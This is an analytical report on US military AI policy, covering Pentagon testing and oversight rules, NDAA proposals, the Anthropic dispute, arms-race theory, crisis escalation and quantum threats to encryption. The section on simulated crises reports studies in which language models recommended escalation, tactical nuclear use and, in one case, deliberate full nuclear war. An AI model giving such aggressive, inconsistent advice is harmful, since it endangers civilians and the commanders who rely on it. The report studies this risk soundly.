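Hegseth's supporters can point to accidents that better use of machines would have prevented. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members, under stress during a fight with Iranian gunboats, reported that it was descending towards them.

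The strongest evidence comes from a system that keeps F-16 fighters from crashing into the ground. Pilots sometimes pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. If the software calculates that the jet is about to crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force began fielding the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

That record supports automation but gives little support for deploying it quickly. Engineers had worked on the idea since the 1980s, and they tested at length to make sure that the software would not seize control when a pilot was deliberately flying low. Its task is also narrow, since avoiding the ground doesn't involve an enemy who uses disguise or jams radars. But F-16 pilots kept dying in preventable crashes during those decades, and anyone weighing the risks of early fielding also has to count the deaths it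 might have prevented.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons but exempts several kinds, including human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Many uses of a Patriot battery would probably qualify, although the Patriot is the clearest example of how such a system can kill friendly forces. The exemption reflects the need to respond quickly to incoming missiles, but the review takes place long before any attack and would not delay the response.

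The directive requires engineers to retest important safety features after a software update and to test any new way the weapon can behave. This is a reasonable response, because a weapon's clean record from before the update no longer applies. How well it works depends on whether the services have the people and test ranges to keep up with frequent updates.

A larger gap is that the directive governs weapons but not the software that recommends targets. A system such as Maven can influence thousands of strikes without being an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each one. In its draft of the FY2027 NDAA, the House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the Pentagon's rules to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The Pentagon would have a year to write the new rules, which would have to set requirements for operator intervention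 and for testing in proportion to the risk, but also include procedures for fielding systems rapidly after a major change to their software or data.

The Senate committee's version was more specific. Liang reports that it would turn the existing review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to keep records of how it selected its targets, which investigators would need after an accident. The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June could weaken the directive's existing safeguards, and a law would make that harder.

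### The test office and the money for testing

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office from 94 people to 46. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The office approves the services' plans for testing major systems, judges whether the results are convincing and reports to Congress. It is valuable because it is independent, whereas a programme manager who is behind schedule has a strong reason to read an ambiguous result favourably.

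The FY2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The Senate committee's bill would expand the office's duties, making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons perform as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

No public total appears to exist for what the Pentagon spends on testing AI. Much of the money is inside the budgets of individual programmes, so the true total is certainly larger than the identifiable amounts. The July 2025 reconciliation law provided $124 million for AI at test ranges, or about 9 per cent of the $1.4 billion it explicitly set aside for AI. The Pentagon's breakdown of the $53.6 billion request for Drone Dominance has no separate line for testing.

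The independent test office had a budget of about $350 million in FY2025, roughly 0.04 per cent of the Pentagon's total. If the proposed cut starts from a similar level, it would leave about $117 million, equal to around 0.1 per cent of the $102.5 billion requested through reconciliation for AI, drones and related equipment. The comparison is rough because the office also oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles. Still, independent scrutiny appears to be shrinking while the Pentagon seeks far more money for systems that need such scrutiny.

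Congress may also move some testing closer to the people who want the drones. The Senate bill would allow the President and the Pentagon to create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, and a committee staff member told Breaking Defense that the command would have "some test and evaluation authorities". The command would probably understand drones better than a small central office does, but, like West's drone office, it would have an interest in fielding the systems it evaluated.

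### Incident reporting in the defence bills

The House committee's draft would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents, which Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein, describes as the first of its kind. Units would have to report promptly if an AI system caused unintended harm, went outside its approved limits or seriously damaged a mission's performance. They would also have to report near misses, meaning events that could foreseeably have led to significant harm. The draft would protect people from retaliation if they reported in good faith.

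An official would sort the reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or Pentagon-wide response. For the most serious reports, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before anyone continued using the system. Congress would receive a report every year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and the main trends, and the Pentagon could put only the sensitive parts in a classified annex.

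This would fill part of the gap in the public evidence. Someone could notice, for example, if two boats collided because of the same fault that had stopped a drone a month earlier. But the annual report does not have to include how many systems are in use or how often units use them, and without those numbers nobody could calculate a failure rate. A rise from 50 incidents to 250 might mean that the software had become worse, that units were using it five times as often, or that people had become more willing to report incidents.

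The same draft would also push the Pentagon to deploy AI faster, with a goal of putting new models on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The goal applies to services such as GenAI.mil rather than to weapons, and the models would still need security testing. Thirty days may well be enough for automated tests of a writing assistant. But the draft requires officials to measure how long approval takes but not how often the approved models fail, so they could face more pressure to be quick than to be careful.

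The Senate committee also proposed a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its bill had more than a dozen provisions on AI, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). One would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and another would order a study of whether soldiers who rely on AI lose essential skills. Such a loss would matter for safety because a supervisor who can no longer do the job unaided is less likely to notice the software's mistakes.

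On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the NDAA, and the House published its own. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test centres, test areas for small drones, and autonomy standards for uncrewed boats. These sections could make testing quicker and more realistic, but an authorization cannot by itself reverse the cut in the test office's budget.

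Toh and Ayoub, like the Center for American Progress, want Congress to set binding safeguards, and the committees' proposals would partly do so. Even on the most favourable reading of the bills, safeguards have so far moved more slowly than deployment. Congress would be adding them after the Pentagon had fielded much of the software, cut its test staff and ordered drones in large numbers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

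While Congress was considering rules for military AI, Anthropic, one of the suppliers, tried to set some by contract. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement.

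Anthropic went to court to challenge its designation as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

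Anthropic and the Pentagon both have reasonable concerns about safety. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, and keeping an unreliable model out of a weapon prevents the accidents it would have caused there. The Pentagon worries that a company could change or withdraw software that troops depend on in battle, which could also get people killed. Promises in private contracts are a poor way to settle the dispute, because companies can change their policies and the public often cannot read the terms.

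The "any lawful use" standard is weak in a different way, because it leaves reliability to the Pentagon's own tests and reviews. A weapon can be lawful to use and still fail more often than its operators expect. The standard also limits what a single company can achieve by refusing. The Pentagon has agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well, so Anthropic's refusal may have affected which models the military uses more than what it uses them for.

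## Whether the build-up makes escalation more likely

The build-up could make war more likely in two ways. The United States and China might each raise spending in response to the other, until both are more heavily armed and more suspicious than either wanted. AI in the field might also make a crisis harder to contain, even if neither budget was growing. There is little evidence so far that either country's spending closely follows the other's. The second risk is more plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from games and simulations, because the two countries have never fought each other with these systems.

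### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who pioneered modern weather forecasting, also used equations to study the causes of war. In his model of an arms race, one country spends *x* on arms and its rival spends *y*. Their spending changes over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The first country arms faster when its rival spends more (*ky*) and slows down as its own spending becomes a burden (−*ax*). The constant *g* represents its other reasons for arming, such as a grievance over lost territory. The corresponding constants for the second country are *l*, *b* and *h*.

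When neither budget is changing, the first country spends (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*). Spending settles at that level if *ab*, which reflects the burden of arming, is greater than *kl*, which reflects how strongly the two countries react to each other. If *kl* is greater, spending grows without limit.

Suppose the countries are identical, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 10. As long as *k* is below 1, each country's spending settles at 10/(1 − *k*). The last column of the table assumes that both start by spending 20 and that time is measured in years.

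| Reaction to the rival (*k* = *l*) | Spending settles at | Spending after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 35 |
| 1.1 | Never settles | 47 |

Slightly stronger reactions can therefore make spending keep rising instead of levelling off. Even in the race where spending eventually settles at 100, it rises by more than 70 per cent in the first two years, so a few years of fast growth do not show that spending will keep rising indefinitely.

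Richardson's model assumes that each side's way of reacting to the other never changes, and that leaders respond to a rival's total spending rather than to particular weapons. Richardson tested it on the years before the First World War, when France and Russia were arming against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The yearly increases in their combined budgets from 1909 to 1913 lay almost on a straight line, as he expected. But there were only four increases, which many other theories would fit as well.

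### Whether American and Chinese budgets react to each other

China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year, too steadily to look like a year-by-year reaction to the United States. SIPRI estimates that American spending fell in 2025 while China's kept rising. It has also put China's military spending at around 1.7 per cent of its economy for more than a decade, which suggests that spending follows economic growth. Chinese leaders could still be reacting over a decade rather than a year, but this would be hard to distinguish from a long-term plan.

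The American budget may soon change much more sharply. The House bill for FY2027 would raise regular defence funding by about 28 per cent, and Hegseth justifies much of the increase by pointing to China. He also wants money for a missile shield and for operations in the Middle East, which belong partly in Richardson's *g*, the term for motives other than the rival's spending. Beijing announced its 2026 budget a month before Washington published the FY2027 request, so the earliest official Chinese figure that could show a response is due in March 2027.

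The two countries react to each other more visibly in what they buy than in how much they spend. China built long-range missiles that threaten American aircraft carriers, and the Pentagon started the Replicator drone program in response to China's larger forces. This security dilemma can get worse even if both budgets stay the same, because a government can move money from tanks to drones, and a model that tracks only each country's total military spending misses that shift.

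Nobody can estimate *k* or *l* for military AI alone, because that would take comparable yearly figures for both countries, and the only public dollar estimate for China comes from contracts signed in 2020. This makes it difficult to use spending data to settle whether Scharre is right to doubt that military AI amounts to an arms race.

### Whether arms races lead to war

The political scientist Michael Wallace published the best-known count in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He checked whether both sides had been arming unusually fast before each of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Paul Diehl recounted the disputes in 1983 and got a very different result.

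| Count | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, ended in war | Other disputes | Of these, ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Much of the gap comes from the two world wars. Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so a war with many participants appeared many times in his data, whereas Diehl merged connected disputes. Diehl also defined a military build-up more simply, as both sides raising their spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over three years. In his data, disputes still escalated to war more often after a build-up (25 per cent) than without one (14 per cent), but one fewer war would have reduced the 25 per cent to 17.

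Susan Sample re-examined the question in 1997, using disputes up to 1993. She found that build-ups did make war between major powers more likely, and that some of the disputes Diehl had counted as peaceful came only a few years before a war between the same countries. She later found that the link held before 1945 but not afterwards. Nuclear weapons may explain the change, since leaders who expect to lose their cities in a war have a strong reason to avoid one.

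All three researchers began with disputes, so they left out any arms race that prevented one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison avoided this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by starting with pairs of rival states and identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that both disputes and wars were more likely during arms races. Rider, Findley and Diehl found in 2011 that arms races raised the risk of war mainly between states that had been rivals for a long time.

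Even a strong link between arms races and wars doesn't prove that arms races cause wars, because governments also arm when they expect one. Suppose that 20 out of 100 pairs of rivals have a bitter territorial dispute, and half of those 20 go to war whether they arm or not. The other 80 pairs never fight. If 16 of the pairs with a dispute and 8 of the others arm, then 8 of the 24 pairs that arm will fight (33 per cent), compared with 2 of the 76 that don't arm (about 3 per cent). The pairs that arm fight far more often, even though arming has no effect on whether they fight.

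The United States and China had not met Diehl's definition up to 2026, because growth in China's official military spending has stayed a little below 8 per cent and American spending recently fell. But they are established rivals, and Taiwan is the kind of territorial dispute that most often leads to war. Historical research gives reason for concern about that combination, but there are too few comparable cases to estimate the probability of war between two nuclear powers in the 2020s.

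### How AI could make a crisis harder to contain

Faster weapons could leave leaders less time to discover a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to judge the report and called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches. AI could give someone in Petrov's position more time by checking the data faster. But if each side expects the other to act within minutes, commanders may use the time they save to strike sooner.

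Automated systems can also escalate by reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to each other's sales, and at the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent. A five-second pause in trading on one futures market helped to stop the fall, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. Two fleets of patrol drones could get into a similar loop if each followed a rule to move closer whenever the other did, and no exchange or other outside body could pause them. Every drone would be working as designed, and neither navy could have tested for the problem, because neither has the other's software.

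Uncrewed systems may make it harder for governments to read each other's signals in a crisis. A government that sends a crewed warship shows that it will risk its sailors' lives, so a rival may conclude that it cares less if it sends a drone boat instead. The rival might then sink the boat as a low-risk warning, without realising that the owner will treat the loss as an attack. When a drone crosses a border, the other side also cannot easily tell whether a commander ordered it, an operator made a mistake or the software failed.

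The most serious fear is of a disarming strike, an attack that destroys a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. China relies partly on missiles that it moves by truck, and these are safe only while American analysts cannot find them all. RAND (2018) warned that the nuclear balance depended on conditions that might not last as machines took over tasks that once required people. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), the experts RAND consulted worried that better software and more sensors could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. They also feared that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information.

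This mechanism works if a country believes it is vulnerable, even if it is not. A government that thinks its missiles are easy to find may build more of them or prepare to launch as soon as it detects an attack, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. Hunting for a country's submarines can create the same fear about the missiles they carry. China is expanding its arsenal, and the Pentagon estimates that it will grow from a little over 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030. But China began the expansion before the recent surge in AI, and American missile defences and conventional weapons give it other reasons to expand.

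### What happened when people played crisis games

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the machines led to escalation the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. RAND concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

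Autonomy is hard to use as a signal because a rival can see a ship leave port but not a change in its software settings. The government has to announce the change and hope that the rival believes it. If the threat is credible because machines will respond automatically, those machines are also harder to hold back after a misunderstanding. RAND's exploratory game showed that players can run into this kind of trouble, but it did not try to measure how often real commanders would.

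CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled series of crisis games from early 2023, in which researchers randomly varied a rival great power's level of AI. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy. They tended to combine several instruments of power, whatever the rival's AI could do. The result is good evidence against the idea that leaders will panic merely because a rival has better AI. It is compatible with RAND's result, because CSIS studied people's uncertainty about a rival, whereas the trouble in RAND's game came from machines that acted too fast.

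### What language models did in simulated crises

Armed forces already use language models for analysis and planning, so researchers have begun to test what the models recommend in a crisis. In an early test, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time control eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. The model chose from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Most of the five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

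*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall choices resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the models strongly. The models were also poor at imitating different people. For example, telling a model that the players were pacifists made little difference to its decisions.

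These were 2023 models, and companies have since made them much better. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

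Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 12 games against its rivals and both sides of one game against itself, so 7 per cent is one case in 14. In that case, Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to the accident rule, which raised its already extreme choices to the maximum, although some of his footnotes describe these outcomes as the model's own choices.

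GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. If the deadline was responsible, a model that seems cautious in tests without one could give much more aggressive advice when a commander tells it that time is running out.

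Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear actions, which included threats as well as attacks. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none ever chose any of the eight available forms of concession or surrender.

A newer and much larger experiment produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

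The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied by country. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The inconsistency between runs is harder to justify, because a staff officer who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice.

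The two sets of results differ partly because Payne counted games and Jensen's team counted single answers. If every turn were independent, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 27 per cent over a game of average length. Reaching Payne's 64 to 86 per cent would take a chance of roughly 6 to 12 per cent per turn. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Payne's models faced opponents who kept escalating and were playing to win, while Jensen's answered a single question.

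Neither experiment shows what a government would do. Both had a model choose a country's actions, but a real leader would have citizens to lose and could reject a model's advice, consult allies or call the other side. Neither team had people play the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and run games many times to produce more than anecdotes.

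The models' behaviour is also fairly easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple interventions that substantially reduced escalation in the game Rivera's team had designed. A military that configures its software carefully could therefore make escalatory advice less likely, but a careless or aggressive prompt could make it more likely.

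### Why AI might calm a crisis

Past incidents suggest that governments accept the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. In 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, China held the 24 Americans for 11 days, and the two governments argued over an apology. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, and China returned it within five days. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

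Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, found the same pattern in experimental crisis games he ran with national security professionals for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Some groups lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft, and those that lost a drone responded with less force. But players were also more willing to send drones on risky missions. If a lost drone is a third as likely to provoke retaliation as a lost crewed aircraft, and governments send five times as many drones as crewed aircraft into danger, there will be more retaliation overall. The benefit depends on whether drones replace crewed patrols or add to them.

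The India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 fits both sides of this argument. The two nuclear powers used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time, and the fighting ended after four days. Drones may have let both governments respond without risking pilots, but they may also have made the exchange last longer than it would have with aircraft alone. One short conflict, in which both sides also used missiles and artillery, is not enough evidence to decide between these views.

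Better warning could calm a crisis too. In 1979 screens at American command centres showed what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found nothing and stood down. AI could compare many more sources in the same few minutes, and could reassure a government that a rival's troops were only training. Such checks work only if the sources are independent. If one model interprets all of them, a single flaw could make every source seem to confirm a false alarm.

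Large numbers of hidden drones might also make it safer to wait. A government whose defences would survive an opening strike is under less pressure to attack first and can take time to find out what is happening. But rushing drones to Taiwan during a crisis could look to Beijing like preparation for a wider war.

A RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual earlier technologies were usually "an enabler, not a prime cause" of failures of deterrence, which is a reason not to blame AI alone. The risk was greatest when several technologies together aggravated an older source of conflict. That describes Taiwan fairly well, where drones, cyber weapons and faster targeting would all add to a dispute that dates from 1949.

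### Agreements on human control

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time leaders of the two countries had jointly said so. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of this commitment. But the Lima statement included no means of verification. It also did not cover AI that warns of an attack or advises on a response, so a leader could base the final decision on a machine's mistake and still comply.

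The two governments have not turned the statement into a treaty, and Washington has opposed attempts to develop the principle at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although all four accept human control in principle. They presumably objected to the UN's role or the resolution's wording. China did not vote against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which a committee of the Assembly approved by 166 votes to 5.

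Most governments have steadily supported rules on autonomous weapons, though the UN General Assembly's resolutions on these weapons are not binding. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with China among eight abstentions, according to the United Nations. The text warned of "miscalculations" and of weapons "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour of the latest resolution in autumn 2026.

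Countries negotiate rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was not yet public at the time, and campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken it.

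A review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. The members agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding (The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

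The agreement is a little better than the dead end in Deen's headline, though the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, went further and called it a significant achievement. Members will start drafting an international instrument and will have to work out which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But the work will probably last until late 2028, by which time the Pentagon plans to have bought more than 200,000 small drones, and any of the 128 governments could still block the result.

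Some observers want governments that support a treaty on autonomous weapons to negotiate one outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage their use and limit their spread, but it would do little about a crisis between the United States and China unless both signed it.

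A narrower agreement between the United States and China might be easier to reach. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been harassing each other, agreed on rules for keeping their distance and signalling their intentions at sea. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such rules could help with both misread signals and machines that provoke each other. They would also be easier to check than a limit on AI, because a navy doesn't need to inspect a drone boat's software to see whether it keeps its distance.

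## What quantum computers and sensors could do to codes and nuclear deterrence

A large quantum computer could decrypt much of the secret traffic that governments send today, and quantum sensors might one day help to find nuclear-armed submarines. Replacements for the vulnerable codes exist, and the United States has begun to install them. Physical limits make submarines hard to detect, and better sensors can only partly overcome those limits. In December 2026 two AI companies disclosed weaknesses in some current codes that are unrelated to quantum computers, which makes replacing the codes more urgent.

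### How Shor's algorithm breaks public-key encryption

Two computers can use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product, *N*. Anyone can encrypt a message with *N*, but decrypting it requires the primes. In the common version, RSA-2048, *N* has 617 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor a number that long in a reasonable time.

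In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could do it, by turning factoring into a search for a repeating pattern:

1. Choose a number *g* smaller than *N*, and take the remainders when *N* divides *g*, *g*², *g*³ and so on. The remainders eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle is the period, *r*.
2. Put the qubits into a combination of a vast number of exponents and compute the remainders for all of them in one pass.
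3. Apply a quantum Fourier transform, which makes answers that don't fit the period cancel out and those that fit reinforce each other. Reading the qubits then gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out *r*, sometimes after several attempts.
4. If *r* is even, calculate *g*^(*r*/2) − 1 and *g*^(*r*/2) + 1. Each usually shares a prime factor with *N*, and an ordinary computer can find it almost instantly.

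If *N* = 21 and *g* = 2, dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, which then repeat, so the cycle's length, *r*, is 6. Half of 6 is 3, and 2³ is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7, which divides 21, and 9, which shares the factor 3 with 21. For a 617-digit *N*, the cycle is usually so long that an ordinary computer would never reach the end.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that versions of the algorithm also break the other two main public-key systems, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography.

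Once two computers share a key, they encrypt the message with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Nobody has found a hidden period in AES that Shor's algorithm could exploit. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, cuts the number of guesses to about its square root. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the attack takes about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps, or roughly half a million years at a million steps a second. A 256-bit key would put the attack out of reach.

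But an attacker who recovers the key from the public-key exchange does not need to break AES. Armed forces that deliver their keys by courier avoid this weakness, though courier delivery is very laborious.

### How large a machine it would take

Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) gave the best-known estimate, 20 million. The Congressional Research Service still used that outdated figure in May 2026.

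*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate from 20 million qubits to under a million without assuming better hardware. Both estimates are for machines on which one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. Gidney's method does approximate arithmetic with many small remainders, so the machine never has to hold the whole 2,048-bit number, and it stores idle qubits more compactly. It also runs for up to a week instead of eight hours. Much of the reduction in qubits came from this longer run, since 20 million qubits running for eight hours come to about 6.7 million qubit-days and a million running for a week come to 7 million. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) has since cut the estimated time for a million qubits to 2.66 days.

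Even lower estimates assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) connects each qubit to many others, which makes error correction more efficient. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move, but each round of error correction takes a thousand times as long as in Gidney's design. Its smallest machines for RSA-2048, with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, would probably need years to break one key. Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat qubits", which almost eliminate one of the two main kinds of error.

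| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

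A smaller machine may not be easier to build. The cat-qubit design assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without one type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that makes cat qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a machine with half a million qubits of a well-understood kind may be more feasible than one with under 100,000 qubits and Pinnacle's connections. Half a million would be enough to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, so quantum computers may break these shorter keys, which many newer systems use, before they break RSA-2048.

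Today's machines are far smaller. According to Cain and colleagues, the most advanced processors in March 2026 had at most a few hundred working qubits. Physicists had trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array but had not computed with them. In September the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the company's code detects errors but does not correct them, so it is no use for a calculation that lasts days.

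Error rates are falling, though. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Shor's algorithm must run billions of operations without an error. If the Helios rate applied to every operation, a billion of them would still produce about 5,000 errors.

The timing is uncertain. In March the GAO thought a codebreaking quantum computer might be 10 to 20 years away, while some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service expect a prototype between 2030 and 2040. Forecasts based only on qubit counts can easily put the date too late, because a single paper can present a better algorithm that needs a smaller machine.

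### Stealing data now to read it later

A spy agency can record encrypted traffic today, including the exchange that set up the key, and store it until a quantum computer can recover that key. Switching to new encryption afterwards can't protect the messages already recorded. Security officials call this practice "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA (2026) said in October that adversaries were already doing it.

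Decrypting every intercepted message would still take too long. At Pappalardo and colleagues' estimated speeds, one quantum computer could recover about 116 RSA-2048 keys a year, or about 8,500 elliptic-curve keys at an hour each. Many modern systems create a new key for every session, so a spy agency with one machine would have to choose its targets.

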